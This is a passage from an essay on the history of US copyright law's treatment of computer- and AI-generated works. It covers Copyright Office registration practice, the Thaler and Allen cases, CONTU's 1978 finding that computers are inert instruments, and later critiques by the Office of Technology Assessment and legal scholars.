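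The Office's practice had been somewhat stricter than the manual's wording suggests. According to a footnote in CONTU's report, by 1978 the music section asked for specific information about authorship whenever an applicant had composed with a computer. It registered the piece only if the applicant had exercised "sufficient control" over its production, which requires more than just any contribution.

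Either standard depended on the examiner knowing that a computer had been involved, and the 1984 manual left it to the applicant to say so. The Office did not ordinarily make findings about events outside the Office, though it could ask for an explanation if a statement looked odd and use general knowledge to question a claim. Where there was reasonable doubt whether a court would uphold a claim, it registered the work anyway, usually with a warning letter. Anyone who knowingly made a false statement in an application risked a fine of up to $2,500. These rules were sensible for an office with hundreds of thousands of claims a year, but under them a computer-generated work with a human name on the form would be registered without question.

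### The increase that came late

The expected increase was slow to arrive. In the following year total registrations fell for the first time in fourteen years, from 293,617 to 286,866, after Congress raised the basic fee from four dollars to six. The passage on difficult kinds of work in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Sixty-Ninth Annual Report of the Register of Copyrights* (1966) covers computer programs, of which the Office had received 36, and "music of chance", in which a composer writes general instructions and the performers produce whatever notes result. It does not mention computer-made songs or drawings. The examiners' unease about randomness had shifted to works made without computers. Kaminstein reported that some people thought chance music a hoax and others a major art form, and he doubted whether it was always the writing of an author.

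Nobody can say how many computer-made works the Office registered over the next five decades, because the forms had no question about computers. If applicants left the machine out, as the Division expected, its files cannot show whether it was right about the numbers. The subject stayed marginal until generative models arrived. In March 2023 the Office described questions about computer authorship as "no longer hypothetical", because people were now applying to register AI-generated material (U.S. Copyright Office, 2023).

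The prediction of growth came true, but it deserves only modest credit. It included no date or size, and an increase from two or three applications a year was a safe forecast. The prediction about concealment was more specific and better.

### What applicants leave out

*Zarya of the Dawn* is a short comic by Kris Kashtanova, who wrote the story and made the pictures with Midjourney, a service that turns a written description into an image. Kashtanova applied for registration as the author in September 2022 without mentioning AI on the form, and the Office registered the entire comic. The word "Midjourney" appeared on the cover, but the Office later explained that an examiner could not tell from this that an AI system had made the pictures.

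Soon afterwards the staff found social media posts in which Kashtanova described how the comic was made. In February 2023 the Office cancelled the certificate and issued a narrower one that covers the text and the selection and arrangement of the words and images, but not the images themselves. The division follows Kaminstein's 1965 list almost item by item, with selection and arrangement attributed to the human and artistic expression to the machine.

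As the Division had foreseen, an examiner had registered a work without knowing facts that would have led the Office to limit the registration. The Office learned those facts only because Kashtanova talked about them openly, and an applicant who had kept quiet would probably still have the full certificate. Nova Southeastern University's copyright office made the same point about Thaler, whose picture looks like a person's work and would probably have been registered if he had not named a machine as its author.

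The Office responded within weeks. Its March 2023 guidance requires applicants to disclose any AI-generated material beyond a trivial amount, briefly explain what the human author contributed, and exclude the rest from the claim. People who had already registered works without doing this were to correct the record. This was the first general instruction to address the gap the Division had described fifty-eight years earlier.

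The Office still relies on the applicant's word. Applicants remain subject to a fine for knowingly false statements, and a court can disregard a registration if the applicant knowingly gave inaccurate information that would have led the Office to refuse it. But in 2022 the Supreme Court held in a dispute over fabric designs that an honest mistake about the law excuses such an inaccuracy. An applicant who sincerely believed that writing a good prompt made them the author might therefore keep the registration.

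In its January 2025 report on AI and authorship, the Office said it had registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material. It registers more than 400,000 claims a year, so at most roughly one registration in a thousand disclosed such material. The number is low partly because an author who uses a chatbot to suggest plots and then writes the book alone has nothing to disclose, and many people who generate a picture or a song never apply. Even so, such a low figure is very hard to reconcile with how widely people were using these tools by then. Most likely, many applicants do not know they must disclose AI-generated material or ignore the requirement, and the Division's forecast has come true on a far larger scale than it could have foreseen.

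The examiners of 1965 could not have prevented applicants from concealing a computer's role, because they lacked the staff to investigate and had no reliable test for machine authorship. Such a test is still largely lacking. But they could have asked about computer use on the registration form. They revised the music form, the most heavily used, that same year, and had just written down their reason for asking. The question would have given the Office a count of computer-assisted works from the 1960s onwards and made omitting a computer's role a false statement. The Division worried about concealment but did not take this step, the easiest available. It had seen only a handful of such works and was struggling to keep up with its ordinary post.

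### Thaler's easy case

Thaler openly credited a machine when he applied to register "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". His form, preserved in the court file *Thaler v. Perlmutter* as part of *Administrative Proceedings* (2022), lists the author as "Creativity Machine" and describes what the author created as "2-D artwork, Created autonomously by machine". The picture dates from 2012. The Office dates the application to 2018 in its guidance, while the appeals court gave the date as May 2019.

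The form also describes the picture as a work made for hire, because Thaler wanted the law to treat him, as the machine's owner, like an employer whose staff had made it. The idea has some logic, since a company can be the author of a painting and it is not obvious why the painter has to be human.

The Office refused the application and then two requests to reconsider. The law blog The Volokh Conspiracy quotes from the final refusal, of February 2022. In it, the Office's review board observed that Thaler did not claim any human contribution, so the board did not need to decide how much human involvement would be enough. For that harder problem it pointed to the current manual, which still uses the "crucial question" from 1965 as its test, in nearly Kaminstein's words.

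Thaler sued, and in court he argued that he had contributed to the picture after all, by building and directing the machine. In August 2023 the trial judge would not consider this argument, because a court reviewing an agency's decision looks at what the agency had before it, and Thaler had told the Office that the machine worked autonomously.

In March 2025 the appeals court held, in an opinion by Judge Millett, that the Copyright Act of 1976 requires a human being to be the author "in the first instance". She relied on the Act's provisions on lifetimes and intentions, on the wording of its rule about employers, and to some extent on CONTU's report. Under the Act, an employer is "considered" the author of an employee's work, which means the employer takes the place of a human creator. A machine's owner therefore cannot become the author by calling the machine an employee.

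The court did not decide whether the Constitution, which allows Congress to protect the writings of "authors", would forbid copyright for machines, so Congress may still be free to change the rule. It also did not decide whether Thaler was himself the author because he had made and used the machine, an argument he had given up during the Copyright Office proceedings. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on March 2, 2026, leaving the ruling in place without endorsing it or setting a precedent.

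*Thaler* was easy to decide because the applicant had answered the 1965 question himself. He said the machine had conceived and executed the picture, and he disclaimed any part in it to get a ruling on whether a machine can be an author. Thaler had designed the system and decided to run it, and a more conventional applicant would have based a claim of authorship on those facts, as Noll had. The Division had described the author as either a person or a machine, but almost all applicants' cases fall somewhere between the two, and the ruling gives them very little guidance beyond confirming that a human has to be involved.

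Jason Allen made a picture with Midjourney and argues that he was its author because he wrote many prompts and chose among the results. The U.S. Copyright Office refused to register it unless he disclaimed the material Midjourney had generated, and he sued in Colorado. In the Office's *US reply brief and cross motion for summary judgment* (2026), government lawyers answered that he had not controlled the image's expressive elements. They added that he could probably have registered the work with the disclaimer.

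## CONTU's finding that computers contribute no authorship, 1975–1978

Copyright Office examiners could rule only on the applications they received, and any change to the law was up to Congress. In December 1974, Congress created CONTU and, in the same Act, asked it whether the law should change. In July 1978, the commission found that a computer contributes no authorship to the works people make with it, that the author is the person who uses the computer, and that Congress did not need to act.

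### A late addition to the mandate

Congress had been working on a replacement for the Copyright Act of 1909 since 1955. By 1967 the draft bills still did not deal directly with computers, and a proper study of the subject would have delayed them. According to CONTU, Senator John McClellan met authors, publishers, librarians and computer users that summer, then proposed a commission to study the problem separately. Some users feared that the new law would keep copyrighted works out of computerised information systems, and asked for three years' freedom from liability. Authors and publishers threatened to block the whole bill if the users got it. McClellan's compromise was to leave the law on computer uses as it stood, and Congress later kept it that way until the commission had reported.

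The quarrel was about copying existing works, and so was McClellan's 1967 bill, at least in the passage the commissioners quoted. The Act of 1974 added another subject, "the creation of new works" with the help of computers or copying machines. The commissioners were not certain where this second subject came from, but they thought it went back to debates of the mid-1960s, and they quoted the Register's 1965 question about whether a human or a machine had conceived the work.

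Official descriptions of CONTU still gave little attention to computer-made works. *Charter of the National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works* (1976) has a paragraph on the commission's purpose that covers only the use and copying of existing works, and it mentions computer-made works in a bracketed phrase further down. The official summary of the commission's functions for 1978, the year it reported, omits them.

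No one was suing over computer-written poems, but publishers and libraries were fighting in court over photocopying. In 1975 the Supreme Court split evenly over whether government medical libraries could copy journal articles.

President Ford named the commissioners in July 1975, seven months into their three-year term. Four represented authors and publishers, four represented users of copyrighted works, and four represented the public. The Librarian of Congress also had a vote. Barbara Ringer, whose Examining Division had predicted in 1965 that there would be more works by computer, was now Register of Copyrights and served without a vote. The four members of the subcommittee on computer-created works were William Dix, a retired Princeton librarian; Rhoda Karpatkin, who ran Consumers Union; Arthur Miller, a Harvard law professor; and Hershel Sarbin, president of the publisher Ziff-Davis.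 The subcommittee had no artist, composer or computer scientist. The commission's one novelist, John Hersey, was on the photocopying subcommittee.

### Two mentions in 23 meetings

The commission met 23 times. Photocopying appears in CONTU's published summaries of 14 of those meetings, software in 11 and new works in two. In November 1976 the commissioners considered reports from all four subcommittees, including the one on new works. They discussed the new works report again on April 20 and 21, 1978, at a meeting where they also heard from four groups about photocopying and voted to accept the software report.

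The commissioners' early briefings covered how people create new works with computers. The commissioners wrote that some of their witnesses were concerned with new works, but no meeting summary names a witness who spoke on the subject. Of the six studies that the commission paid for, three dealt with copying journals and two with software and databases. The sixth, on the interests of the general public, found copyright suitable for computer-produced works as long as it did not impede public access or extend monopoly power.

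Keplinger (1977), the commission's assistant executive director, wrote in *Computer Intellectual Property Claims* that the New Works Subcommittee was trying to decide how much human creativity the law should require, and whether the author was the programmer, the compiler of the data or the machine's operator. He expected to circulate the subcommittee's report and hold hearings on it, as the commission did for software, databases and photocopying, but the summaries record no hearing on new works.

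CONTU's eighteenth meeting, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on November 17 and 18, 1977, came closest to examining machine creativity. The first day was a round table on technologies for collecting, storing and delivering information. The panel included J. C. R. Licklider and Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, an economist, a researcher from Xerox and an executive from a data network. The commissioners later cited nine pages near the start of the transcript for examples of artists using computers to fill in the frames of an animated film. On the second day a consultant presented a survey of the software industry. Several speakers could have told the commission a great deal about machine creativity, but it had invited them to discuss information systems.

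Mostly IP History's *Transcribed Proceedings of CONTU* (2017) links to the transcripts of 22 meetings, where readers can look for stray remarks. The missing transcript is from the May 1978 meeting, which dealt only with procedure.

### The four advisers

In a footnote, CONTU named four experts whose comments it said supported its approach to new works: Weizenbaum, the composer Milton Babbitt of Princeton, the computer scientist and artist Kenneth Knowlton of Bell Laboratories, and John McCarthy of Stanford. Only Weizenbaum appears in CONTU's lists of witnesses, for the round table in Cambridge. The other three must have advised the commission in some other way, and McCarthy did so by letter.

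The four people the commission consulted were good choices, but two of them used machines to get more control over the details of a work, which made the machine look like a tool. Babbitt composed on a room-sized electronic synthesizer because it would play rhythms exactly as he specified them, and Knowlton had written a programming language for making animated films. Weizenbaum had written ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, and became a prominent critic of artificial intelligence after seeing how seriously people took the program. The four did not include Lejaren Hiller or Harold Cohen, who were trying to find out how much of a composition or a drawing a program could determine, although the commissioners did cite Hiller and Isaacson's book.

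The rest of their evidence on the arts was thin. They cited a 1971 book on computer graphics, a *Newsweek* article from the same year, a few works on computer music, and a *New York Times* article that appeared while they were finishing the report. They also cited a British government committee that had reached the same conclusion in 1977. They called the committee's treatment "rather summary", though their own took about three printed pages.

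### What McCarthy wrote

The commissioners wrote that someone had suggested to them that artificial intelligence able to create works independently was "too speculative to consider at this time". Their source was a February 1978 letter from McCarthy, a two-page reply to Keplinger, who had sent him a staff paper on who owns computer-created works. The text, dated February 8, survives in a file from his laboratory's computer, Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Comments on Ownership of Computer Created Works* (1978).

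McCarthy wrote that the question of whether a machine can be creative was unsolved and controversial, but he did not call the idea too speculative to consider. His own opinion was that "machines can in principle be creative". He added that this depended on a good definition of creativity, which his field did not yet have, and that nobody could convincingly claim that any existing program was "significantly creative".

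Unless McCarthy sent a second letter that month, the commissioners reported his view of what machines could do in 1978 but left out his view of what they might ever do. The omitted part contradicts what the commissioners went on to claim about computers in general. They did have a fair reason to set the question aside, since the leading expert had told them it was unsolved and lacked even a definition.

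McCarthy's main advice was that creativity was a false issue, because copyright should encourage people to produce useful things and make them available. He imagined someone who uses a public program to sort a public telephone directory by number, so that customers can look up whose number they have. The person only arranges to run the program every month, pays for the computer time and storage, and advertises. McCarthy saw no creativity in that, but thought the person should have protection against copying. By the same reasoning, someone who ran the five-note tune program and sold the results would own the tunes.

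McCarthy expected people to fake creativity if the law required it. The owner of the reversed directory might redesign the display just to add a creative element, and courts would then have to decide which features were genuine. The commissioners still required at least a minimal human creative effort, and they listed McCarthy among the experts who supported them. They had some grounds for listing him, since he had called the staff's considerations "cogent", and they probably had little choice about requiring originality. In 1991 the Supreme Court held, in a case about a telephone directory, that hard work alone is not enough for copyright.

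McCarthy's other idea did better abroad. Section 9(3) of Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 is close to what he had proposed for the directory. His prediction about faked creativity also looks reasonable now, because an American who wants copyright in a machine-made picture has a good reason to paint over part of it.

McCarthy made one more prediction, in a comment on the commission's database report. He wrote that it was hard to tell what information computer programs would extract from databases and what would become of it. A definition of fair use, the rule that permits some copying without the owner's permission, might therefore produce "unexpected anomalies" if its drafters forgot that programs would read databases too. American courts now have to decide whether fair use covers the training of generative models.

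### The argument in steps

The commissioners' reasoning on new works, in CONTU's *Final Report*, goes as follows:

1. Computers that can create works independently do not exist, and it is too early to consider them.
2. A computer is an "inert instrument". It works only when a human activates it, directly or indirectly, and then does only what people direct it to do, in the way they direct.
3. A computer therefore contributes no authorship to a work, any more than a camera or a typewriter does.
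4. The author is therefore the person who employs the computer, provided that this person makes at least a minimal creative effort when producing the work.
5. Existing law covers such works, and Congress need not act.

The commissioners gave two different reasons for their conclusion. The first, that no computer could yet create independently, was true in 1978 but could later become false. The second, that computers are inert, was a claim about computers at any time. If it is right, no computer will ever create anything independently, and the first reason is unnecessary.

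The commissioners based their general claim about new works on their investigations and on "society's experience with the computer", so they turned a fact about the machines of 1978 into a permanent claim about all machines. McCarthy had just given them a more careful version, limited to present programs. By contrast, the commission's own Software Subcommittee was, according to Keplinger, very concerned not to tie its recommendations to existing technology, and for that reason kept technical jargon out of its definition of a computer program.

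Hersey raised a related objection when he opposed copyright for computer programs. He argued that a program, unlike written instructions, does the work itself, which no true writing had done before. He wanted the law to keep human beings and machines separate. This reasoning could easily have led him to ask who writes what a program produces, but he was arguing about copyright in the programs themselves, and no commissioner published a separate opinion on new works.

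### Testing the argument on a generative model

Computers do work only when a human activates them, since a person still has to start a generative model. But CONTU's word "indirectly" is broad enough to cover a program that ran by itself for a year after somebody switched it on. It would also cover a painter who set to work because a patron had sent a letter, though nobody thinks the patron painted the picture.

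The claim that a computer does only what people direct it to do has two meanings. It can mean that the machine carries out the instructions in its program, which is as true of a generative model, which only does arithmetic, as of a payroll program. It can also mean that a person has specified what the machine will produce. This is true of a typewriter, which prints an A when someone strikes the A key, but false of a generative model, because nobody chose the sentence it writes next. CONTU's conclusion about authorship needs the second meaning, since a person who merely caused some words to appear has not written them, but the commissioners' evidence supported only the first.

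In 1978, CONTU could have seen the difference between setting a computer's rules and choosing its output. For computer music, it cited Hiller and Isaacson's *Experimental Music* and an article on registering music of chance. The Illiac computer had followed Hiller and Isaacson's rules exactly, but neither man had directed it to write any particular note.

The conclusion that a computer contributes no authorship is harder to assess. It is still correct under American law, which requires a human author. But the commissioners then treated the user as the author of the whole work, as if the user must have authored everything the machine had not. That reasoning works for a typewriter, which adds no expression of its own. A generative model does add expression, such as the faces, light and brushwork in a picture. These would be original if a person had made them, but often no person did, so they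 have no author.

The commissioners accepted that some computer output, such as "2 + 2 = 4", is too slight to be copyrighted. They did not consider the case of a detailed picture that would qualify if it had an author.

CONTU's comparison of the computer with a camera is much better than its comparison with a typewriter, because a photograph is full of details that the photographer did not plan. In 1884 the Supreme Court upheld the copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had arranged the pose, the costume and the light. So even with a camera, authorship depended on what the human had decided. The user of a generative model describes a scene and finds out afterwards what it looks like, whereas even a press photographer who takes hundreds of frames and keeps one has chosen where to stand and recorded something that was there.

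The commissioners wrote that in every case the work will result from the data, the instructions in the program and "the direct discretionary intervention of a human". That still describes a Midjourney picture quite accurately, if the training images are the data and the typed description is the intervention. They assumed that the human share would be large enough to make somebody the author. It was for A. Michael Noll, and in most of the commissioners' examples, such as an artist choosing lines and colours with a computer's help.

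The analogy still fits many uses of generative models. A novelist who asks one to find spelling mistakes is using a tool, and so is a photographer who has one remove a lamp post. Whether a computer is a tool depends on what the person leaves it to decide, so the same model can be a tool in one use and not in another.

### The person who employs the computer

The commissioners said the "obvious answer" was that the author of a computer-produced work is "one who employs the computer". They admitted that this answer's simplicity might hide some problems, but they went on to discuss only familiar ones. If several employees produce a statistical table, their employer is the author. If volunteers produce one as a team, they are joint authors and can agree on their shares.

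The Copyright Office returned to the question in its January 2025 report on copyright in AI-generated works. It had far more evidence by then, including more than 10,000 responses to its 2023 call for comments. The Office concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not give a user enough control to be the author of the output. It treated a prompt as a set of ideas, which copyright does not protect, and the output as the system's expression of them.

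The Office illustrated this with a long prompt for a picture of a cat in spectacles and a robe, reading the Sunday paper and smoking a pipe. The picture matched most of the description. But the prompt did not mention the cat's breed, pose or expression, so the system supplied them. It also gave the cat a human hand to hold the newspaper, which was not in the prompt.

The Office holds that revising a prompt many times does not strengthen a user's claim to authorship, because each revision only produces another chance result. A user who ran the tune program fifty times and kept one result would gain nothing from the fifty runs. If that user then changed an E to a G, the change would be human, but one note is probably too little to copyright. The Office does accept a claim to whatever a person visibly contributes, such as a hand-drawn sketch that remains recognisable in the output or a creative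 arrangement of several outputs.

The Office and the commissioners agree that no new law is necessary. The commissioners thought existing law was sufficient because it made the user the author, whereas the Office accepts that it leaves many users without protection but sees no good case for giving them more. The commissioners' legal prediction that the existing Act would be adequate has therefore held up so far, but not for the reason they gave.

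Jason Allen, the sort of user the commissioners had in mind, won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022 with his Midjourney picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*. By his account he entered at least 624 prompts, and he then touched up the result with other software. The commissioners required at least minimal creative effort at the time of production, which 624 prompts would seem to far exceed. The Copyright Office refused to register the picture because it considers how much control the user had over the expression, not how much effort he made.

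CONTU's report contains both standards. Its main text requires minimal creative effort, while its footnote on the Copyright Office's practice with computer music requires "sufficient control" over production. The commissioners presented the two as the same approach. In 1978 they nearly were, since almost anyone who made the effort to create a picture by computer also controlled how it came out. With generative models, a person can put in the effort without controlling the result, and Allen's suit involves such a case.

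In 2026 both sides in *Allen v. Perlmutter* were asking the federal court in Colorado to decide the case without a trial. Allen's best argument is that, like a photographer, he had an image in mind and kept working until the machine produced it. The Copyright Office's best answer is that a client who sends an illustrator 624 notes has done much the same, and the illustrator is still the author. I find the Office's argument stronger for the picture as a whole, but less so for the parts Allen altered himself.

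### The 1978 text as evidence in *Thaler*

Stephen Thaler, unlike Allen, claimed that his machine was the author. Judge Millett ruled against him, citing the commission's 1978 conclusion to support her reading of the Copyright Act of 1976.

The report is imperfect evidence of what Congress meant, because an outside commission finished it almost two years after Congress passed the Act. The Act's drafters had also stated that they were not dealing with computer issues, which they left to the commission.

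Still, it deserves some weight. Congress had asked the commission about new works before it passed the Act. The Act's temporary freeze, as Keplinger quoted it, applied to an owner's rights over the use of a work in computers and did not cover who counts as an author. Congress also had a chance to disagree in 1980, when it passed amendments that, according to The IT Law Wiki, followed the commission's recommendation on software. It left the rules on authorship unchanged, but this is weak evidence that Congress agreed, because the commissioners had told it that no change was necessary.

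The commission also influenced the ruling indirectly, through the wording of the Act. Judge Millett observed that the Act treats machines as tools wherever it mentions them, and one of her examples was its definition of a computer program as instructions used in a computer "to bring about a certain result". Congress added that definition in 1980 on the commission's advice, and the Software Subcommittee had used nearly the same words in 1977.

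The court needed only the 1978 report's idea of an author. The commissioners took it for granted that an author is a human being, which is decent evidence of how copyright lawyers understood the word at the time. The result did not depend on their claim that computers are inert. The commissioners would have called the facts of the case, as Thaler stated them, impossible, because he had told the Copyright Office that his machine worked autonomously.

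### The advice to keep watching

The commissioners argued that computers raise no special problem, but acknowledged that computer science promised changes in the creation of works "that cannot be predicted with any certainty". They recommended that Congress and the Copyright Office continuously monitor the effect of computers on authorship. Congress would take up the subject whenever it held hearings on computers in society, and the Office would tell Congress if it found a question that needed legislation.

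This advice was good and fits the claim that artificial intelligence had not yet arrived. It makes little sense if computers can never be more than inert instruments, because there would be nothing to watch for. The commissioners, or the staff who drafted for them, probably did not fully believe their own generalisation.

The commissioners did little to make the advice effective, though. They set no deadline and did not specify what anyone should count. By contrast, the Act of 1976 already required the Register to review photocopying every five years. CONTU also recommended periodic reviews of any computer legislation that Congress enacted on its advice, to check that it kept up with technology. Since the commissioners proposed no legislation on new works, those reviews would not cover the subject where the technology would change most.

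The Copyright Office could not have told Congress whether computer-made works were becoming more common, because its registration forms still did not ask about computers. In 1986, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment took a serious second look at computer authorship and rejected CONTU's comparison of computers to inert tools, but Congress did not change the law on authorship.

The subject came back to Congress once generative models were in wide use. In October 2022 Senators Thom Tillis and Chris Coons asked the Copyright Office and the Patent Office to set up a national commission on AI, which would in effect have been a successor to CONTU. The Copyright Office instead began its own study in 2023. CONTU had asked the Office in 1978 to keep Congress informed, and in its January 2025 report from the new study, the Office promised to keep monitoring the technology and the law in case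 its conclusions needed revising. The report limited its finding about prompts to the systems that existed, which CONTU had not done with its finding about computers.

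## Critics of the tool analogy: a congressional agency and law scholars, 1969–1997

For almost eight years, CONTU's comparison of the computer with a camera or a typewriter was the main official American statement on computer authorship. The first official body to reject it was the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency that advised congressional committees on science and technology. According to its *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, committees requested the studies, and the agency's board decided which should go ahead and reviewed every major study before release.

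The Office of Technology Assessment wrote *Intellectual Property Rights in an Age of Electronics and Information* (1986) at the request of five members of Congress, including the chairmen of the two subcommittees that handled copyright. The staff held seven workshops, used two opinion surveys and talked to more than 130 people. The workshop on the creative process included an actor, a songwriter, a photographer, a graphic artist and the science-fiction writer Frederik Pohl, whereas CONTU's subcommittee on new works had included no artists. Melville Nimmer, CONTU's vice-chairman, came to the legal workshop, as did Arthur Levine and Michael Keplinger from its staff. John Hersey, a novelist on CONTU who had opposed copyright in programs, commented on draft chapters.

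### The computer as co-creator

Most of the study is about copying, databases and software. The pages on authorship discuss what the agency called interactive computing, in which a person and a programmed machine produce a work through a series of exchanges. A program that summarises articles contributes much more than a word processor does to a letter, because the same summary might count as an original work if a person had written it. The agency also described SYNGEN, a program that suggested chemical reactions, some of them completely new.

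The agency then quoted CONTU's passage on the "inert instrument" and called it misleading. It argued that CONTU's comparison with a typewriter assumed the computer was an instrument, when the question was whether it was an instrument or a co-creator. Despite their many disagreements, researchers in artificial intelligence agreed that they wanted machines to produce output that people would call intelligent if it came from a human being. It was therefore reasonable to ask whether machines might also produce output that people would call creative by the same standard. The agency called the matter "an open question", which was a fair description in 1986 and would have been in 1978.

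The agency's test, whether a thing would be original if a person had made it, identifies the difficult works that CONTU had passed over, those that seem to have an author but may not. It does not establish that a work has an author. The linoleum with random pebbles in the Copyright Office's 1984 manual might pass the test, although no person had made the pattern.

The agency invented a lawsuit to show how the trouble might arise. A programmer writes a music program called MINSTREL, which picks random notes from the twelve-tone scale, arranges them into pieces by rule and stores the results. A composer chooses a piece he likes and changes it. The program works his changes into its rules and tries again, and over many rounds it learns something of his taste. The composer leaves the laboratory with a floppy disk, a tape and the sheet music of *Etudes for Unaccompanied Computer*, and licenses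 the music to a record company and a publisher. The programmer, who had let him use MINSTREL for free "to see what it could do", sues.

The agency asked who wrote the *Etudes*: the composer, the programmer or MINSTREL. An examiner in 2026 would probably let the composer claim his alterations and his arrangement of the pieces, but not what the program produced alone. The agency also asked who was the author of MINSTREL itself once the composer's choices had changed it. That question is harder, and it is still unsettled for trained generative models, because nobody writes their parameters directly.

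The courts had seen only one case about a user's share in such a work. In 1982 a company accused of copying a video game argued that the player was a co-author, since the pictures on the screen depended on what the player did. The court disagreed, because much of what appeared was the same in every game, whatever the player did. The agency expected this reasoning to fail as programs gave users wider choices, but the courts' interest in control lasted longer than it expected. The Copyright Office now applies a similar idea to prompts, asking how much of the result the user determined. However, a programmer had determined the rest of what appeared in the video game, while there may be nobody who determines the rest of a generative model's output.

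### What the agency asked of Congress

The agency did not propose an owner, as Pamela Samuelson, a law professor who attended its legal workshop and reviewed part of the draft, recalled in Communications of the ACM in 2020. She thought one reason might be that computer authorship was then a "toy problem", since no program had yet produced output of commercial importance. The agency thought courts might not have to react at once, because interactive computing was still limited to pioneering artists with enough computing power. It expected the problem to arise when the techniques became cheap and widely available.

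The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress to face the choice openly. If Congress did nothing, judges would decide with little guidance and "even less expertise", and their decisions would in effect be policy. Congress would also have to consider whether a computer's input, processing and output could add up to an original work of authorship. In its closing chapter, the office warned that more people than ever would have competing claims on the system, and that decisions about who gets which rewards would have to be much more explicit.

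The agency made its most useful point about machine-made works in its discussion of databases. Satellites, electricity meters and oil wells were already producing records automatically, and researchers were working on programs that would translate or summarise documents. American copyright exists to encourage authors, but a program is "indifferent to legal incentives". Copyright in machine output would therefore protect the return on money invested in the machine instead. John McCarthy had recommended much the same thing to CONTU with his reversed telephone directory. The agency did not recommend it, but recognised that it would be a sweeping change. CONTU had not noticed this when it made the user the author and declared existing law adequate.

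The two subcommittees held a joint hearing on the study on April 16, 1986, recorded in U.S. Congress' *OTA report on intellectual property rights in an age of electronics* (1986). No legislation on computer authorship followed. The agency had warned that even if Congress acted at once, it would need to be ready to act again within ten years. Congress withdrew the agency's funding in 1995, and the agency closed that September.

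The closure cannot explain why Congress did nothing between 1986 and 1995, when it could still consult the agency. It probably mattered more when deep learning took hold, because the agency that had raised the question was no longer there to remind Congress of it.

The 1986 study predicted the order of events well. The techniques became cheap, the question became pressing, and Congress left it to others. The study was less accurate about who would decide. The agency expected either the legislature or the courts to confront the problem, but the Copyright Office has made most of the decisions so far. In Stephen Thaler's case, judges also had more guidance than the agency feared, because the Act's provisions pointed to one answer. They have much less guidance when a user claims a picture as his own.

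### Milde: the question in 1969

Law scholars were discussing computer authorship before CONTU existed. Milde's *Can a computer be an author or an inventor?* (1969) appeared in the journal of the Patent Office Society four years after the Register of Copyrights had raised the subject in his annual report. The title combines two questions that the law treats separately, because copyright covers expression and patents cover inventions, and each has its own rule about who first owns the right.

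The proposals that followed are easier to compare using one example. Suppose a user pays a company a monthly fee for a program that writes stories, and types, "A lighthouse keeper gets a letter meant for her dead sister." The program returns two thousand words. The user did not choose the keeper's name, the contents of the letter, the ending or any of the sentences, and nobody at the company has read the story. The program learned from other people's stories, whereas RACTER, the closest product on sale in 1984, used sentence patterns that people had written in advance.

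Answering Milde's question does not settle who owns the story. If the answer is yes, the program is the author, but a program cannot sign a licence or sue, so the law must find somebody to hold the rights on its behalf. The most likely candidate is the company, because it owns the machine. Thaler made the same argument about his picture. If the answer is no, the user and the company still have to show that one of them is the author, and it may turn out that neither is.

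American courts have now ruled that a computer can be neither an author nor an inventor, both times in cases brought by Thaler. A federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that an inventor must be a human being, and the ruling on his picture followed in 2025. Few of the scholars would have been surprised by either result. Grimmelmann (2016), in *There's No Such Thing as a Computer-Authored Work*, reviewed the articles on the subject from Milde onwards and found that most "sensibly conclude that computers are not authors, for now at least". The scholars disagreed mainly about which human being, if any, should be considered the author instead.

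### Butler: a presumed author

Butler (1982), in *Can a Computer be an Author*, was the first of these critics to write after CONTU's report was published. He disagreed with its prediction that existing law would cope, because he found that some works created largely by computer fell outside federal copyright. He thought these works needed protection for the same policy reasons as other works, and he looked for a way to provide it.

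Under his solution, the court first presumes that a machine-made work has a human author. If the work meets the other requirements of copyright, the court then decides which individual most deserves to own it.

For the lighthouse story, the judge would assume an author, check that the story was not copied and was more than trivial, and then weigh the user's claim against that of the people behind the program. The user asked for this story, and the programmers made it possible for anybody to have one. RACTER's programmers would have had a strong case, since they had written so much of its output. With a generative model, the credit would be shared among hundreds of engineers and the thousands of writers whose stories it learned from, none of whom did anything in particular for this story. A judge might well choose the user or divide the rights, but until the judgment a magazine that wanted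 to print the story would not know whom to pay.

If the other side can rebut the presumption, it fails in exactly the cases Butler worried about, where the evidence shows that a machine did nearly everything. If nobody can rebut it, the court stops looking for an author and awards property to people who deserve it, and it is hard to see where a court would get that power. Congress could pass such a rule, but American courts have to apply an Act that gives copyright to authors.

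The law never adopted Butler's remedy, though something like its first step happens by accident whenever an applicant doesn't mention the program and gets a certificate. His diagnosis was much better. Four years after CONTU told Congress that there was no gap, he had found one, and most generated pictures and stories now fall into it.

### Samuelson: the user

Pamela Samuelson published *Allocating Ownership Rights in Computer-Generated Works* in 1986, the same year as the agency's study. She predicted that as artificial intelligence programs became better at helping people make music, building plans, chip designs and chemical formulae, people might fight over who owned the output. Her examples were sensible for the time, and more of them came from industry than from art.

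She proposed that the user should own the output. Her reasons were practical. The user causes the work to exist in a lasting form and can usually decide whether to polish it, publish it or throw it away, so rewarding the user does the most to bring the work to the public. The programmer has already been rewarded by selling or licensing the program, and would be rewarded twice by owning everything it later produced. A programmer's ownership would also be almost impossible to enforce, because users could hide that they had used the program.

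Under this proposal, the user owns the whole two-thousand-word lighthouse story despite having written only one line of it, and the company keeps the copyright in its program. The main advantage over Butler's scheme is that the magazine knows whom to pay. In *Ex Machina*, Denicola later used similar reasoning to conclude that the user should own the work. He argued that anyone who starts the creation of computer-generated expression should count as its author, since otherwise a growing body of works as valuable as human ones would go without copyright's incentive.

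Samuelson's reasons for giving ownership to the user would apply equally to a user who had only decided to press a key. The American Act gives copyright first to the author, so a court that followed her would have to call the user an author because the user makes a convenient owner, which reverses the statute's order. The court would also be moving from rewarding authorship to rewarding whoever brings a product to market, a shift the Office of Technology Assessment had described that spring. There is nothing wrong with that as policy, and Britain's Parliament took a similar step two years later. Congress did not, and in 2025 the Copyright Office saw no good case for it.

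Her argument about incentives has also weakened with time. In 1986 a user needed an expensive machine and some skill to get anything worth publishing out of a program, and might not have bothered without some prospect of reward. The lighthouse story takes a minute to produce, and people would probably ask for just as many stories if they could not own them.

### Miller: nothing new since CONTU

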